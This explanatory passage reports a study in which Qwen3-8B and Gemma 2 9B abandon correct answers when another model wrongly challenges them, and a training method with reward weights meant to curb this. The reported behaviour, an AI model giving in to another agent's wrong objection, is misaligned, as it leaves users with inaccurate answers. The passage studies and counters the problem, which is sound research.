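Training a model to be stricter with itself could also make it abandon correct answers. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, found that two models already did this when another model disagreed with them, much like the simulated pupils who gave in to any teacher's feedback. When its first answer was right and the challenge was wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer only 53.3% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B only 25.1%. When the first answer was wrong and the challenge was right, the figures were 84.1% and 93.2%.

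The researchers trained the models to rule on objections to their own answers. Each model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context, even if the answer seems right. It then returns to its first role, rules on whether the objection's answer is correct, and gives a final answer. The researchers score the first answer, the ruling and the final answer against an answer key. The model gets no reward for arguing against its answer, so it has no incentive to make its objections weak.

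With the published reward weights, a model that starts with a right answer earns 2.4 for rejecting a wrong challenge and 0.5 for accepting it. A model that starts with a wrong answer earns 1.4 for accepting a right challenge and −0.5 for rejecting it. Both mistakes carry the same penalty of 0.5, so the reward discourages rejecting right challenges as well as accepting wrong ones.

After this training, the models gave up right answers less often than versions trained with more ordinary methods. The average difference across 11 strong challengers was 25.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 for Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary methods included training for accuracy alone and training a model to judge its answer before committing to it. Both improved the first answers, but the models still gave in to challengers about as often as before.

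The models were trained only on objections they wrote themselves, but the skill transferred to objections from other models, including stronger ones. The experiments on self-verification showed the same transfer from a model's own text to others' text, but with solutions instead of criticisms. Removing the content of the criticism, along with the part of the reward that depended on it, reduced the gain by between half and two thirds.
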